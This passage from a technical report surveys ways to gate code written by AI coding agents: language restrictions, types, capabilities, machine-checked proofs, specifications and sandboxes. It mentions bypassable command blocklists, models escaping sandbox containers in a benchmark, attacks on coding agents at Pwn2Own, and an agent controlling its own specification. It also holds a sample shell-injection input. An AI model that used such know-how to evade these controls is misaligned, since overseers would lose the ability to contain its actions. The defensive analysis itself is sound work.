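A team can reduce refusals by making agents write code that is easy to analyse, most simply by restricting the language. If a gate forbids `eval`, reflection and `shell=True`, and lets code start other programs only by a fixed name with a list of arguments, it can rule out the shell injection in the example by checking the syntax tree. An agent would have to write line 2 differently but could keep the export feature.

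Such a gate should list what is allowed, because lists of what is forbidden tend to be incomplete. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on controlling agents' actions. One of them, ShellSieve, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Depending on the kind of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists could be circumvented.

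Types offer more flexibility than a ban. A type is a label that tells the language what kind of value a variable holds, and a type checker refuses code that uses a value of the wrong kind. The functions in the example could have these types:

```python
def quote(text: str) -> SafeWord: ...
def make_cmd(name: SafeWord) -> SafeCommand: ...
def run(cmd: SafeCommand) -> None: ...
```

The original line 8 no longer passes, because `name` is ordinary text (`str`) and `make_cmd()` accepts only a `SafeWord`. The checker compares each call with the types declared by the called function, so it doesn't have to trace data through the whole project. A reviewer still has to read `quote()` and `make_cmd()` carefully, and the gate has to stop any other code from creating values of the two safe types.

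The checker also rejects `make_cmd("all")` in `nightly()`, although that call was never dangerous. The agent has to write `make_cmd(quote("all"))` instead, which is a small change in this case. But not every type system gives a guarantee. Livshits and colleagues mention that TypeScript's is unsound, though very useful in practice.

Capabilities go further by restricting what code can do at all. A capability is a reference to a resource that also carries the permission to use it, and code can't forge one. In ordinary Python, any function can import `subprocess` and start a shell. In a capability-safe language, such as E or Pony, a function can use only what its caller has handed to it:

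```python
def export(request, user, archive):
    name = request.args["name"]
    if user.is_admin:
        archive(name)
```

If `archive` can do nothing except pack the folders under `/data`, this function can't delete a file or contact another server, even if its author made mistakes. A gate can establish that from the function's parameters without analyzing its body. This would help with the harmful scripts that taint analysis misses, since a script without a capability to delete files can't wipe the wrong directory. It wouldn't help if someone removed the administrator test, because `export()` would still have `archive` and could use it for anybody.

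Recent research on agents mostly applies this idea to the agent's own actions, not to the programs it writes. PORTICO, one of six access-control systems in Rashidi's survey, gives an agent permissions that expire when the subtask they were meant for ends. Another, the Open Agent Passport, checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to zero, assuming nobody had tampered with the checking software. Only one of the 39 papers is mainly about static analysis of code written by agents.

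### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest kind of conservative gate requires the agent to submit, along with its code, a formal proof that the code meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step of the proof.

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the gate only has to check a finished proof, which is a mechanical task that always ends. The search for a proof may never end, and if the agent can't find one, the gate rejects the program.

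Proof checking suits language models well because it doesn't require trusting them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Until recently, the obstacle to proving code correct was the amount of work it took. In CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Dafny is a programming language whose built-in verifier finds many proofs automatically, but programmers often have to add hints, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. Few developers know how to write these hints, and Dafny's team has been training language models to write them.

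Some developers now have agents write the proof and the program together. A blog post from the security company zkSecurity describes using Claude Code to write programs directly in machine instructions, along with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The method follows a 2013 paper.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that language models can write such proofs for existing software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

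The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs about all inputs up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for any input under 64 MB, the program is proved to exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

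The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the core of the Rocq proof assistant checks them.

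Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. In some cases it repaired a library before proving it safe, so the guarantee covers the repaired version, not the one already on people's computers.

The limits of the guarantee are quite specific:

| | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour | no crash, memory error or failed assertion | that the library computes the right result |
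| code | what the 239 test programs can reach | other ways of using the libraries |
| input | under 64 MB | larger inputs |
| program | one thread, all libraries built in | several threads, libraries linked when the program starts |
| computer | a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with fixed memory | x86 and ARM processors, faulty hardware |

The last two rows exclude most installations. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM and link them, when the program starts, to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

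Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, has begun to close this gap. Within about six weeks it produced a proof covering a complete run of a small x86 program with glibc built in. Such a program is considerably harder to verify. For example, one routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the library Anthropic used, but 316 in the version glibc uses on Zellic's processor. The proof assumes that exact processor and does not rule out a crash while glibc is starting up. Still, at this pace the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

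The restriction on behaviour matters more for the flaws in this report. A successful command injection doesn't crash the program. `export()` runs the attacker's command and exits normally, so it could satisfy the property that Claude proved for the 239 test programs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes the wider problem that logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules about how a program should work, rarely cause a failure that an automatic tool can detect.

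### Somebody has to write the specification

A proof can rule out logic bugs too, once somebody has turned the unwritten rules into a specification. For `export()`, it might say:

*If `export()` runs a command, the user is an administrator, and the command is `tar czf /tmp/out.tgz /data/` followed by a folder name from an approved list.*

A program that meets this specification has no command injection, can't archive `../etc` and still has its administrator test. If an agent deleted the test while tidying up the code, the old proof would fail and no new one would exist, whereas taint analysis would miss the deletion.

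But somebody had to know that only administrators may export folders, and even this specification has gaps. It doesn't cover who can read `/tmp/out.tgz` afterwards. On a shared server, other users may be able to open the file even though the proof is valid.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the code of a software kit for building agents into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't establish that the rest of the code is correct. Their company sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in experts being needed, but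 their argument holds regardless of that interest.

Models can also write specifications. ScienceToStartup quotes an evaluation in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of problems, although a stricter automatic comparison accepted fewer. Such problems come with a description of what the function should do, but the rule about administrators might not be written down anywhere. An agent that misunderstood the rule could make the same mistake in both the program and the specification, and the proof would still succeed.

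Sometimes a program passes its tests, but the prover can't settle within its budget whether the program is correct. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* calls this case *prover-limited*. Anthropic published specifications for some programs that Claude could not prove. A gate that required proofs would have to reject all of these programs, including any that were safe, and it would need a new or adapted proof after every change.

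Whatever the proof takes for granted can also contain flaws. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes fuzzing a verified data-compression program. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a similar case, a bug in a system whose core components had formal proofs in Lean. The proofs established strong properties, but only of certain parts.

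### Code written to do harm

Malicious code is harder to catch than mistakes because its writer can target a tool's known blind spots, while a mistake falls into one only by chance. The recall figures in this report come mostly from mistakes, or from flaws planted without a particular tool in mind, so they may be much too high for malicious code.

Capabilities and proofs are more reliable because neither depends on the program's author acting in good faith. Both still assume that the policy's author is honest, as Rashidi observes of all the enforcement methods in the survey. If one agent writes the program, its specification and the list of permissions, a valid proof may guarantee very little. Someone else should therefore write the specification, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

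### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and passwords a running program can reach. It only has to control the current run, so it doesn't need to predict every possible one. If an agent tests `export()` in a sandbox with a copy of `/data` and no network, passing the name `x; rm -rf /data` destroys only the copy, even if nothing identifies the command as an attack.

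The same protection works for scripts that are harmful in themselves and for code that an analyser has wrongly passed. Rashidi's survey suggests it needn't add much overhead. One system, DeltaBox, saves and restores the state of an agent's environment in a few milliseconds, so a mistake is easy to undo.

Sandboxes have flaws too. SandboxEscapeBench planted known weaknesses in containers, a common type of sandbox, and capable models found and exploited them. Claude Code once had a vulnerability that could let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, competitors demonstrated real vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The contest accepted only attacks that crossed a security boundary during ordinary use.

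A sandbox also protects only what is outside it. Once a team merges and deploys `export()`, the program runs on a server with the real `/data`, and the command injection is still there. The team should sandbox the deployed program too, since that could keep an attacker away from the rest of the server. But the program needs access to the company's folders to do its job, so an attacker who takes it over can read them as well.
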